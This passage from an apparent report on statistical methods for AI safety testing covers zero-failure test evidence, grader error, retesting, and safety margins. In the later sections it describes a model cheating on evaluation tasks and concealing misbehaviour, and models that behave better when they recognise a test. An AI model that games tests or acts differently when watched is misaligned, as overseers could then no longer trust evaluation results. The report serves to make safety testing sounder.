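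Kaur defines the "evidential ceiling" as the largest change in the odds that one result can produce with a given number of prompts. With at most 100,000 prompts, a test with no failures can't halve the odds that a harm's rate is elevated if the elevated rate is below about 0.0014%. For harms that rare, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks. The paper does not claim that help with biological weapons, for example, is this rare, because nobody has reliable figures.

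The formula gives the number of clean trials that a tester needs, but not the chance of getting them. A model with an acceptable failure rate of 0.5% gets through 915 prompts without a failure only 1% of the time. A longer test that allows some failures is much fairer to such a model. With k failures, the likelihood ratio is:

Λ = (p₁/p₀)ᵏ × [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ⁻ᵏ

In a test with 10,000 prompts, a result of 65 or fewer failures reduces the odds that the model's failure rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by a factor of at least 100. A model with a 0.5% failure rate will have 65 or fewer failures about 98% of the time.

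### When one failure carries more evidence

Setting k to 1 gives the evidence from a single failure. The table shows Kaur's results for 520 prompts. In each row, the acceptable rate is half the elevated rate.

| Elevated rate | Clean result (bits) | One failure (bits) | Rate that one failure favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.78 | 2.77 | acceptable |
| 0.5% | 1.88 | 0.88 | acceptable |
| 0.1% | 0.38 | 0.63 | elevated |
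| 0.01% | 0.04 | 0.96 | elevated |
| 0.001% | 0.004 | 0.996 | elevated |

When the acceptable failure rate is half the elevated one, exactly one failure in n prompts is stronger evidence for the elevated rate than no failures is for the acceptable rate if the elevated rate is below about 0.69/n, or 0.13% for 520 prompts. For very rare harms, one failure gives almost exactly one bit of evidence, because a failure is twice as likely at the elevated rate.

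According to the paper's summary, a clean result "outweighs" a single failure at higher rates, which is easy to misread. At a rate of 1%, 520 prompts should produce about five failures, so a single failure is also evidence for the acceptable rate, though weaker evidence than a clean result. A single failure is evidence against the acceptable rate only at rates below about 0.27%.

A failure also shows that the model can produce the harmful output, which matters for a capability threshold. Kaur estimates the strength of this evidence from the chance of a false alarm. A reproduced finding with a 5% chance of being a false alarm multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by about 20. A clean result on ordinary prompts barely changes these odds if the model rarely shows the ability.

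### An audit of eight test suites

Kaur applies the calculations to eight public test suites of 250 to 2,100 prompts each. Seven have at least 299 prompts, so zero failures in any of these suites would support the 1% requirement if the prompts were independent.

None of the test suites is large enough to show that a model's failure rate is below 0.1%. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would show no failures 59% of the time on AdvBench, 73% of the time on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, and 12% of the time on even the largest suite. To show that the rate is below 0.001%, a tester needs about 300,000 trials without a failure, more than 140 times the size of the largest suite.

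Comparing two models is harder than checking one against a limit. If one model has a failure rate of 1% and another has 0.5%, the suites' chances of detecting the difference range from 15% to 59%. A test with an 80% chance of detecting it needs about 3,700 prompts for each model.

These figures depend only on the number of prompts and on assumed failure rates. Kaur did not run any models on the suites, so the audit shows what tests of this size can establish but doesn't rank the suites by quality. Two of the eight don't measure unsafe responses. The 250 prompts from XSTest are harmless requests that test whether a model refuses too often, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions about safety. Kaur includes them because developers cite them to support similar claims.

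### Better tests instead of more prompts

The likelihood ratio depends on how differently safe and unsafe models behave in a test. Kaur therefore extends the formula to any procedure for provoking harm. Let q₁ be the chance that the procedure succeeds against an unsafe model and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A failed attempt then carries this much evidence:

evidence in bits = log₂[(1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)]

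Suppose a team of experts succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails against a model, the result provides 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable. About 4,400 prompts without a failure would provide the same evidence if an unsafe model fails on 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05%. However, an acceptable model would pass the expert test 90% of the time but would get through the 4,400 prompts without a failure only about 11% of the time.

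If the team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, a failed attempt provides only 0.58 bits of evidence that a model is acceptable. A high success rate against unsafe models is therefore not enough to make a failed attempt strong evidence, although it is often the only figure that evaluators report.

An expert who sends 100 prompts and adapts each one to the previous answer has run one independent trial. To get a second, the tester has to start again with a different expert or random seed.

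The rates in these examples are illustrative, and real rates are hard to measure. Estimating q₁ requires a model known to have the dangerous ability. Estimating q₀ is harder still, because it requires models known to be acceptable. A laboratory may have only one or two suitable models of each kind, so both rates could be very uncertain. The argument may therefore be more useful for choosing between procedures than for calculating the exact value of a clean result.

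### Deriving the standard of evidence from costs

The required value of τ can come from the costs of the two possible errors. Let L be the cost of a false pass divided by the cost of a false fail, and let O be the odds before the test that the model has the elevated rate. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost if the odds after the test are at most 1/L. The odds after the test are O × Λ, so:

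τ = 1/(L × O)

If a regulator considers a false pass 100 times as bad as a false fail and starts from even odds, τ is 0.01. The test then needs 915 clean trials for a 1% rate and 92,097 for a 0.01% rate, as shown in the last row of the earlier table.

This is better than a fixed 5% risk of a false pass because the standard becomes stricter as the harm becomes more serious. But the starting odds matter as much as the costs. If the odds are ten to one that the model is acceptable, the tester needs 458 clean trials for a 1% rate instead of 915. If they are 100 to one, no test is needed. If they are ten to one that the model is unsafe, the tester needs 1,372. These odds are a prior, so the regulator has to fix them in advance, along with the costs.

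### How far the argument depends on its assumptions

The calculations assume independent trials, but test sets often contain related prompts. In Kaur's example, groups of 25 similar prompts with a correlation of 0.1 within each group reduce the effective number of trials by about 70%. If AdvBench's 520 prompts were correlated in the same way, they would count as about 150 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures would rise from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

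A model that recognises tests would violate the assumption more seriously. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) gives the example of a malicious AI that has an independent 1% chance of misbehaving in each test. Passing enough tests can lower the odds that an AI is malicious from even to less than one in 20,000. But if a malicious AI could tell tests from real use and behaved well in every test, passing would not change the odds.

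The assumption of **a fixed grading rule** matters because the rule determines which event the tester counts. Counting borderline answers as unsafe raises the failure rate and can make failures common enough to test for. Kaur regards this as one way around the limit for rare harms. But the test then measures the rate of borderline answers, which is useful only if the tester knows how they relate to the serious harm.

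The choice of which two rates to compare is the most arbitrary of the three assumptions. A clean result on 520 prompts gives 3.8 bits of evidence if the tester compares a 1% failure rate with an acceptable rate of 0.5%, 6.8 bits if the acceptable rate is 0.1%, and 0.8 bits if it is 0.9%. The confidence bound of 0.57% doesn't depend on this choice, so it is the better figure to report when nobody has agreed on an acceptable rate in advance.

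The limit for rare harms also applies only to ordinary sampling. Kaur notes that the limit would move if testers found a method where the number of trials rises more slowly as the harm becomes rarer. One candidate is importance sampling, in which the tester makes harmful outputs more frequent and then corrects for this by giving each one less weight. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), estimates from 1,000 such samples for each request mostly matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) instead uses signals from inside the model to find partly written answers that seem to be leading to the harmful event, and devotes more of the samples to them.

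These methods of estimating rare events can fail without warning. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) report that some estimates fall to zero and others are systematically too high or too low. When they penalised underestimates more heavily than overestimates, methods that tend to overestimate performed best. They tested only small models.

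### Certifying a limit set by a public authority

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, start from the acceptable failure rate rather than the test results. They argue that laws such as the EU AI Act require developers to show that high-risk systems are safe but don't define acceptable risk in numbers. They follow the example of aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours.

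They propose two stages. In the first, a public authority fixes the acceptable failure probability and the range of input variations in which it applies. Levy and Perl see this as a political decision, like setting a speed limit, which the developer should not make. In the second stage, the developer uses a statistical test to show that the system meets the limit. The test, called RoMA, was designed for classifiers, which are models that assign labels to inputs. It has four steps:

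1. Take an input that the model classifies correctly and make many randomly altered copies within the permitted range.
2. Run each copy through the model and record the highest confidence score that the model gives to any wrong label.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If they don't, rescale them with a standard formula, the Box–Cox transformation, and check again.
4. Use the average and spread of the scores to calculate the chance that an altered copy raises a wrong label's score above the level that counts as a failure.

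A second tool, gRoMA, repeats these steps for a representative sample of inputs from one category and averages the results. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for the error of an average, to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. The system receives a certificate if this bound is at or below the authority's limit.

Using a normal distribution, the test can estimate failure rates too low to observe directly in the sample. If the failure level is six standard deviations above the average score, the calculated failure rate is about one in a billion, even if the tester made only 1,000 altered copies. By the rule of three, a direct test would need three billion trials without a failure to support a rate that low.

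But 1,000 copies can't show whether the distribution is still normal that far from the average. Suppose one alteration in 100,000 makes the model react completely differently and fail. A sample of 1,000 copies would miss it 99% of the time, and the true failure rate would then be 10,000 times the calculated one. Levy and Perl acknowledge that an unlucky sample can lead to a false certificate.

Experiments so far don't show that RoMA is accurate at low failure rates. Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, compared RoMA with exact calculations for small networks and found errors of up to about one percentage point. For one network with a true failure rate of 10.6%, RoMA estimated 9.6%. A one-point error would be as large as the whole failure rate that the 1% requirement allows.

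In *gRoMA*, Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) tested an image classifier with 100 images per category. The scores, which measure how often small changes to an image leave the model's confidence almost unchanged, were between 99.5% and 99.9%. However, they allowed an error of five percentage points, so the result could not certify a failure rate below 1%. They also left out images that the model misclassified before any alteration, although its accuracy was only 93.7%. A car's braking system certified this way could still miss pedestrians even in clear images.

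Hoeffding's inequality is also very conservative. For values between 0 and 1, it requires about 15,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%, whereas the exact calculation requires 299. Levy and Perl illustrate their proposal with an automatic braking system and a limit of one failure in a billion hours, but present it as a proof of concept and report no measured failure rate.

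### The difficulty with language models

The evidence on language models comes from two versions of BERT, a small model with 110 million parameters. Levy, Ashrov and Katz trained both to label film reviews as positive or negative, then replaced words with similar ones to produce up to 1,000 variants of each sentence. The confidence scores for a sentence's variants followed a normal distribution for 82% of sentences with one version of BERT and 75% with the other.

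They then introduced typing errors by changing single characters. The scores did not follow a normal distribution, even after the Box–Cox transformation, so the method's formal guarantee no longer applied. The estimates were still close. From a sample of 500 sentences, the researchers estimated that the two models kept the correct label 94.4% and 93.9% of the time, and an exhaustive count gave 94.6% and 93.8%. An error of 0.2 points is small next to a failure rate of over 5%, but it would be twice a limit of 0.1%.

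When the scores are not normally distributed, Levy and Perl suggest either counting every variation, which is feasible only for small problems, or certifying a narrower range of inputs for which the scores are normally distributed. For example, a developer could certify a model for word substitutions instead of typing errors. Narrowing the range weakens the first stage of their proposal, because the developer would choose the inputs partly by whether the test works on them. Levy and Perl would require the developer to state which inputs the certificate leaves out, but users would still make typing errors that it doesn't cover.

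The 1% requirement raises two further problems. A chatbot writes whole answers, so it has no single confidence score for "unsafe" that RoMA could use. RoMA also covers only random variations and excludes attacks by design, but people who want harmful answers choose their words carefully.

*BEAVER* (2025) describes another way to certify language models, which combines guaranteed bounds for individual prompts with random sampling of prompts. In a privacy test with 300 prompts, it showed with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in the wider population were risky for each of the five models. A few hundred prompts are enough to show that a model is this unsafe, but showing that failures are rare takes more.

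The division into two stages does not depend on RoMA. An authority could set the 1% limit, define the population of harmful requests, and let an independent tester apply the exact binomial calculation. The authority would also have to set the confidence level, which Levy and Perl don't include among its decisions. Raising the level from 95% to 99% would lengthen the zero-failure test from 299 trials to 459.

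## Errors that more samples do not remove

A longer test or a higher confidence level protects only against chance errors. If the grader mislabels responses or the test prompts differ from real requests, extra trials give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. They also don't stop a developer from repeating a test until the model passes. Conversely, a requirement that covers many categories of harm gives a good model many opportunities to fail by chance.

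### Grader error

A grader can miss an unsafe response or raise a false alarm about a safe one. Let D be the detection rate, which is the share of unsafe responses that the grader labels unsafe. Let F be the false-alarm rate, which is the share of safe responses that it labels unsafe. If the true failure rate is p, the test measures on average:

measured failure rate = D × p + F × (1 − p)

When failures are rare, almost all responses are safe, so even a low false-alarm rate can account for most of the measured failure rate. If a model's true failure rate is 0.1% and the grader has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the measured rate is 1.09%. The model fails the 1% requirement even though its true failure rate is a tenth of that limit. Only about one in twelve of the responses that the grader flags is unsafe. A model that never gave an unsafe answer would still have a measured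 rate of 1%.

Missed failures cause false passes. If the grader misses half of the unsafe responses and raises no false alarms, a model with a true failure rate of 1.8% has a measured rate of 0.9%. Under the rule that limits the risk of a false pass to 5%, this model passes about 5% of tests with 1,000 trials, 25% of tests with 10,000 and nearly 95% of tests with 100,000. The shortest test usually fails the model despite the grader's error because its guard band happens to be wide enough, whereas the guard band in the longest test is only 0.05 percentage points.

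*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automatic safety graders with human labels. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the graders were right only slightly more often than a coin flip. On some types of request, nearly all the graders agreed with one another but disagreed with the humans, so a vote among several graders does not reliably correct their errors.

This probably overstates the error in a complete test, because the humans labelled only responses that another grader, the fifth, had already flagged as harmful. That excludes plain refusals, which are easy to grade. But the flagged responses determine the measured failure rate, and the humans judged only 1,437 of these 6,642 responses (22%) to be harmful.

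### Correcting for the grader

If D and F are known, the tester can solve the formula for the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

estimated true rate = (measured rate − F) / (D − F)

For the two models above, it recovers the true rates of 0.1% and 1.8%. *Noisy but Valid* corrects the limit instead of the result:

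corrected limit = F + (D − F) × required threshold

If the grader detects 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable outputs, the limit on the measured failure rate rises from 1% to 1.89%. If it detects only 50% of failures and raises no false alarms, the limit falls to 0.5%.

The tester has to estimate D and F from a calibration set, a sample of responses that both humans and the grader have labelled. This adds uncertainty that more responses labelled only by the grader can't reduce. *Noisy but Valid* therefore widens the guard band to cover the errors in both estimates.

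Suppose a tester has 10,000 grader-labelled responses and a calibration set of 500 safe and 100 unsafe ones. With the same 90% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate, the wider guard band lowers the limit from 1.89% to about 1.13%. A model that never gives an unsafe answer would then pass only about 60% of the time. This figure is rough because it relies on a normal approximation, and the calibration set would contain only about five false alarms. If the humans instead labelled 600 random responses from the model under test, and the tester ignored the grader, the same model would always pass.

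*Noisy but Valid* gives a condition under which a grader with a calibration set is more likely to pass a good model than human labels alone. For a 1% threshold, a true failure rate of 0.5% and a detection rate of 90%, the condition requires a false-alarm rate below about 0.22%. The paper's main simulations use a threshold of 25%, where false alarms matter much less.

Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a different task, in which graders choose the better of two chatbot answers. None of the seven graders they examined was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to vary less than an estimate based on human labels alone, though one grader was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. They also give a formula for dividing the human labels between safe and unsafe responses. For the 90% and 1% rates, it gives roughly 30 safe responses for every unsafe one, because the false-alarm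 rate contributes most of the error.

Many published calibration sets are small. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, applied the Rogan–Gladen correction with a grader that found 61 of 70 matching pairs of comments and wrongly marked three of 94 non-matching pairs as matches. The measured false-alarm rate is 3.2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.7% to 9%. A calibration set of this size would be far too small for the 1% requirement.

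Reusing a calibration set from another model can produce misleading results, though testers may want to do so, especially when the model under test produces few unsafe responses to label. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which D − F for one grader's labels on answers to biology questions was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for another. The correction divides by D − F, so values this small magnify any error in the calibration. A correction calibrated on only one of the two models ranked the wrong model higher, with apparent confidence.

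Fiedler prefers PPI++, a method that starts from the failure rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it by part of the difference between the grader's results on the test set and on that sample. If the grader is poor, the adjustment shrinks towards zero and the estimate relies on the human labels. However, Lee and colleagues show that methods of this type become biased if the share of unsafe responses differs between the calibration set and the test set. Their correction avoids this bias as long as D and F are the same in both sets. For a safety test, the safest course is to draw the calibration set at random from the responses of the model under test, which makes it more plausible that the share of unsafe responses, D and F all match.

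Humans can also check every response that the grader flags. In a test with 10,000 responses and about 109 flags, this takes little work and removes the false alarms, but it doesn't reveal the unsafe responses that the grader missed. To estimate how common those are, humans have to check a random sample of the responses that the grader labelled safe. If they check 300 and find none unsafe, then by the rule of three, up to about 1% of the responses labelled safe could still be unsafe, at 95% confidence.

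### When the scoring rule decides the result

Sometimes the problem is deciding what should count as a success or failure. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three scoring rules:

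| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The interval for the standard method contains neither of the other two estimates. It reflects uncertainty under one scoring rule but leaves out uncertainty about which rule is right. If a developer had to add safeguards at a time horizon of 100 hours, whether the model had crossed that threshold would depend on the scoring rule.

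Each rule for scoring attempts in which the model cheated has a drawback. Counting them as failures can make the model look less capable than it is, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It used benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not significantly more capable than other leading models. Fixing the scoring rule in advance would prevent a developer from choosing the most convenient one afterwards, but the rule could still be wrong. Reporting results under each rule, as METR did, at least shows how much they depend on the rule.

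### Retesting until the model passes

If a model has a 5% chance of passing a test on each attempt, and the developer can run the test ten times with fresh prompts and keep the best result, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 14 attempts, it is more than half.

Longer tests don't make a model right at the 1% threshold less likely to pass, because the acceptance rule keeps its chance at about 5% for any test length. They do make worse models less likely to pass. A model with a true failure rate of 1.5% has a 10% chance of passing at least one of ten zero-failure tests with 299 trials each, but less than a 1% chance of passing at least one of ten 1,000-trial tests.

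If a test reuses the same prompts, the developer can see which ones the model failed and train it on those. The measured failure rate then falls even if the model is no safer on other requests.

### Picking the best checkpoint

Developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true failure rate of 1%, and the developer tests each one on its own set of 1,000 prompts. The lowest measured rate among them will be about 0.46% on average. Each checkpoint has only a 2.9% chance of meeting the limit of four unsafe responses, but the chance that at least one meets it is 44%. The selected checkpoint's measured rate is too low because the developer chose it partly for its luck, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

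Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the size of this effect for the top-ranked models on 14 public benchmarks. They repeatedly drew small random samples of a benchmark's tasks, picked the leader in each sample and measured how far its score there exceeded its score on all the tasks, then rescaled the result to the full number of tasks. The leaders' scores were 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points too high.

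On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks with results for 173 models, the estimated excess was 0.9 points. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues checked their method by choosing the leader on half the tasks and scoring it on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

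The excess would usually be smaller in a test of the 1% requirement, because a failure rate near 1% varies much less by chance than a score near 79%. It also shrinks as the test gets longer. Keeping the prompts secret does not prevent the excess, because it comes from chance and not from training on the test.

Tuning adds to the problem, for example when a developer tries hundreds of versions of the instructions that accompany every request and keeps the one with the fewest unsafe responses. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recommend ending the search, freezing a shortlist of candidates and evaluating them on separate examples. They repeatedly split those examples into one part for weighting the candidates and another for measuring the result.

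One method estimates the average performance of a weighted mix of the shortlisted versions, but for the 1% requirement the tester needs the failure rate of the one version that the developer will release. The simplest remedy is to choose that version first and then test it once on fresh prompts. Similarly, *Noisy but Valid* recommends that a tester who compares several graders choose one using data separate from the calibration set.

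### Rules for repeated tests

A rule can allow retests if it accounts for them from the start. To keep the total risk of a false pass at 5% over ten attempts, the tester can use the Bonferroni correction, which limits the risk in each attempt to 0.5%. A 1,000-trial test could then allow two unsafe responses instead of four, and the target level for passing on the first attempt with 95% probability would fall from 0.20% to 0.08%.

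More refined corrections may gain little. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that, in simulations with yes/no results, the Bonferroni correction detected a real effect 21.0% of the time, and Holm's method, a common refinement, detected it 21.9% of the time.

A sequential test lets the tester check the results after every response and stop early. One version keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each safe response multiplies the score by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008, and each unsafe response multiplies it by 0.002/0.01, or 0.2. Each factor is the probability of that result at a failure rate of 0.2%, divided by its probability at the limit of 1%. The model passes when the score reaches 20.

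If the true failure rate is 1% or more, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, no matter when the tester stops. A model with no unsafe responses passes after 373 trials, and each unsafe response adds about 200. A model with a true failure rate of 0.2% needs about 620 trials on average, compared with the fixed 1,000 trials in the earlier plan.

*CELEUS* (2026) uses running scores with this guarantee, called e-processes, and requires the developer to freeze the model before the tester draws the prompts. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends the approach to tests in which earlier results influence later prompts. It tests whether a system has any failure modes at all, not whether its average failure rate is below a limit.

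The choice of sequential method matters a great deal for rare failures. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a bound on the failure rate that stays valid whenever the tester stops. After n trials, the upper bound is the measured rate plus:

√(ln(2 × log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n))

Here δ is the tolerated risk of error. With δ at 5%, it takes about 32,300 trials without a failure to show that a model's failure rate is at most 1%. The bound is wide because it does not account for how little results vary by chance when failures are rare.

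*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) favours Bayesian stopping rules, since the probability a Bayesian analysis assigns to each failure rate doesn't depend on why the tester stopped. That property doesn't by itself limit how often a bad model passes. A tester who stops as soon as the results look good enough will still pass more borderline models than one who doesn't.

None of these methods determines when a retrained model counts as a new one. A fresh test is reasonable if the developer has fixed a serious fault, but if almost nothing has changed, retesting is another attempt with the old model. The rule therefore has to define a new model, and the developer has to report every attempt, including failures.

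### Passing many categories at once

Safety requirements often apply separately to categories such as weapons, self-harm and fraud. If a model has a 95% chance of passing in each of twelve categories and the results are independent, its chance of passing all twelve is 0.95¹², or about 54%. The chance is higher if the results are positively correlated, for example because one faulty grader affects every category.

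To pass all twelve categories with 95% probability, the model needs a 99.57% chance of passing each one. The table shows how this requirement changes the target level when each category has its own 1,000-trial test that allows four unsafe responses.

| Categories | Chance of passing all at 95% each | Chance needed in each for 95% overall | Target level in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 0.197% |
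| 4 | 81% | 98.73% | 0.136% |
| 12 | 54% | 99.57% | 0.104% |
| 30 | 21% | 99.83% | 0.084% |

With twelve categories, the model must be nearly ten times safer than the 1% requirement in every category, instead of about five times. Longer tests reduce the effect, and with 10,000 trials per category the target falls only from 0.70% to about 0.62%.

Dividing one 1,000-trial test among twelve categories would leave too few trials for each. Even twelve zero-failure tests of 299 trials each need 3,588 trials. To pass all twelve 95% of the time, a model can give at most about one unsafe response in 70,000.

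Drug regulators face a similar problem when a treatment has to work on several measures at once. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) notes that this requirement lowers the chance of wrongly concluding that a drug is effective. In safety tests, it would be a mistake to relax the rule for each category on those grounds to restore the developer's chance of passing. A model might be very safe in eleven categories but have a failure rate of 1% or more in the twelfth, and its chance of a false pass would then depend almost entirely on the rule for that one category.

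The number of categories matters if a model fails only when there is proof of danger. If a model's true failure rate is at the limit in each of the twelve categories, and the tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is up to 46%. The Bonferroni correction is appropriate in that case, and it protects the developer by requiring stronger evidence of danger before the model fails in any category.

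### Prompts and models that change after the test

A test estimates the failure rate for one version of a model and one mix of prompts. Suppose a model fails on 0.2% of direct harmful requests and on 5% of disguised ones. If 5% of the test prompts are disguised, the overall failure rate is 0.44%. If users disguise 20% of their harmful requests, the rate in deployment is 1.16%, which is above the limit.

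If the tester knows how often each type of request occurs in real use, they can weight the results accordingly. But before release, the developer often has to guess what users will ask. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares predictions from simulated deployment with those from traditional safety tests. The researchers registered their hypotheses and statistical tests in advance and used about 700,000 samples.

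Part of the study is a search for types of failure that nobody expected. A type that occurs in 0.00286% of samples would appear about 20 times in 700,000 samples, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If the search finds no new type that occurs at least ten times, the researchers can conclude that any new type is rarer than 0.00286%. This conclusion assumes that there are at most ten new types and that the search finds every type that occurs ten times or more. It also applies only to real use that resembles the simulation.

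An update can change a model's failure rate on the same prompts, and so can a change of setting, such as switching on the thinking mode, as Latif and colleagues did. A rule can require a new test after each update, but more tests mean more chances to fail, as with many categories. A developer who updates a model monthly and has a 95% chance of passing each test has only a 54% chance of passing all twelve in a year. The developer can shorten the tests for minor changes, but then has to judge which changes are minor.

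### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave better when a prompt looks like a test. If it recognises a share r of the test prompts, the measured failure rate is:

measured rate = r × (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − r) × (rate when it does not)

Suppose a model fails 2% of the time in ordinary use but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 60% of the test prompts, its measured failure rate is 0.8%, and with enough trials it will pass any threshold above that. If it recognises 90%, the measured rate is 0.2%, which appears to leave a comfortable margin.

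Evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) summarises experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which models often mentioned the evaluation in their written reasoning. When the researchers removed this awareness, the models misbehaved more. The size of the increase in such experiments can help a tester estimate how much a test understates the risk.

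The share r is hard to measure. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, uses two measures: how often a model mentions unprompted that it is being tested, and how well it can tell tests from real use when asked. The first misses cases where the model recognizes a test without saying so. The second can overstate r, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. The study also notes that some recognition may be unavoidable, because nobody yet uses such models in the most dangerous situations.

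*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) examines silent recognition of tests in a model built to reveal it through a marker in its output. A statement in the model's instructions that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker. A statement that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect, possibly because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. Changing the model's internal activations worked less well than changing its instructions. A model that learned during ordinary training to recognise tests might respond differently, and might not believe the statement.

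Better-looking results can be a reason for concern. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, openly cheating, and concealing misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such problems, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse ones. If a future model showed far fewer problems, METR would worry that the model had learned to hide them, which METR believes would be impossible to check without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

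### Why a wider confidence interval is not enough

A confidence interval reflects the variation within a test. Unrepresentative prompts, later model updates and models behaving differently when they detect a test create a gap between test and deployment that can't be detected from the test results alone. Widening the interval by a fixed factor doesn't solve this, because the added margin shrinks as the number of trials grows, while the gap may stay the same. For a 1% requirement, doubling the guard band would make a 1,000-trial test impossible to pass, but would tighten the limit in a 100,000-trial test by only about 0.05 percentage points.

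The tester therefore needs an allowance that stays the same however many trials the test includes. For example, if the failure rate in deployment could be up to twice the rate in the test, the tester can apply the usual acceptance rule to a limit of 0.5% instead of 1%. With 10,000 trials, the rule then allows 38 unsafe responses instead of 83, and the developer's target level falls from 0.70% to 0.29%.

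The factor of two is a judgement. Evidence for it can come from comparing earlier models' test results with their behaviour in use, and from experiments that make models less likely to recognise a test. But past models may be a poor guide to a new one, and experts could reasonably disagree about whether the factor should be two or five. The tester should at least state the factor and the reasons for it before seeing the results, because a developer who chose it afterwards could make almost any model pass.

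An allowance also requires some limit on how large the gap could be. If a model recognises almost every test, its measured failure rate is weak evidence of how it behaves in use, and no reasonable factor can correct for that. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model. The model had referred to being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable.

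## How rules and developers set margins in practice

Regulators have started to require safety margins for AI models, but they leave their size to the developer. The main example is the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. A company that signs the code can use it to show that it meets its duties under the EU AI Act, although following the code is not conclusive proof.

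### What the Code of Practice requires

Under Measure 4.1 of the code, a company decides whether a model's risks are acceptable by defining tiers, which are measurable levels of capability, for each serious risk. At least one tier has to be above anything the model has reached. The company explains how it uses the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and applies them with a safety margin.

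The margin has to be "appropriate" for the risk and account for three sources of uncertainty. The risk can grow, for example if the model becomes more capable after the assessment. The assessment can be wrong, for example if the testers did not bring out the model's full ability, and similar assessments may have been inaccurate in the past. The safeguards can fail, for example if users find a way around them.

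Under Measure 7.2, the company must describe the margin in a report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. In the report, the company must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its case for the model would no longer hold.

Neither measure gives a number, a formula or a confidence level. The code also allows companies to estimate risk in words, such as "moderate" or "critical". These levels can't be adjusted by a fraction of a percentage point, so a developer can only add a margin by treating the risk as one level higher than it appears.

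This flexibility is partly justified, because no single number would suit both biological weapons and online manipulation. But it makes the requirement hard to enforce. The code defines "appropriate" partly by best practice, and defines best practice as what the developers of such models accept. If most developers leave margins out, the AI Office has little established practice to compare a report with.

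The code's examples of uncertainty are all errors that taking more samples would not remove. A guard band calculated from the number of trials would therefore cover only part of what Measure 4.1 requires.

The code's mention of past accuracy suggests one way to calculate the rest. Suppose a developer has compared the test results of ten earlier models with their failure rates in real use, and the real rate was never more than 1.8 times the test result. If the new model is comparable to the earlier ones, its ratio has a one-in-eleven chance of being the highest so far. Dividing the 1% limit by 1.8 gives a stricter limit of 0.56%, which allows for this gap with about 91% confidence. For 95% confidence, the developer would need 19 earlier models. Few developers are likely to have that many comparable models, and a ratio from ordinary use is a poor guide to failure rates under deliberate attack.

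### Probabilistic thresholds in the AI Act

The AI Act itself comes closer to describing a statistical test, but for a different group of products: high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 9(8) requires developers to test these systems before selling them, using predefined metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose.

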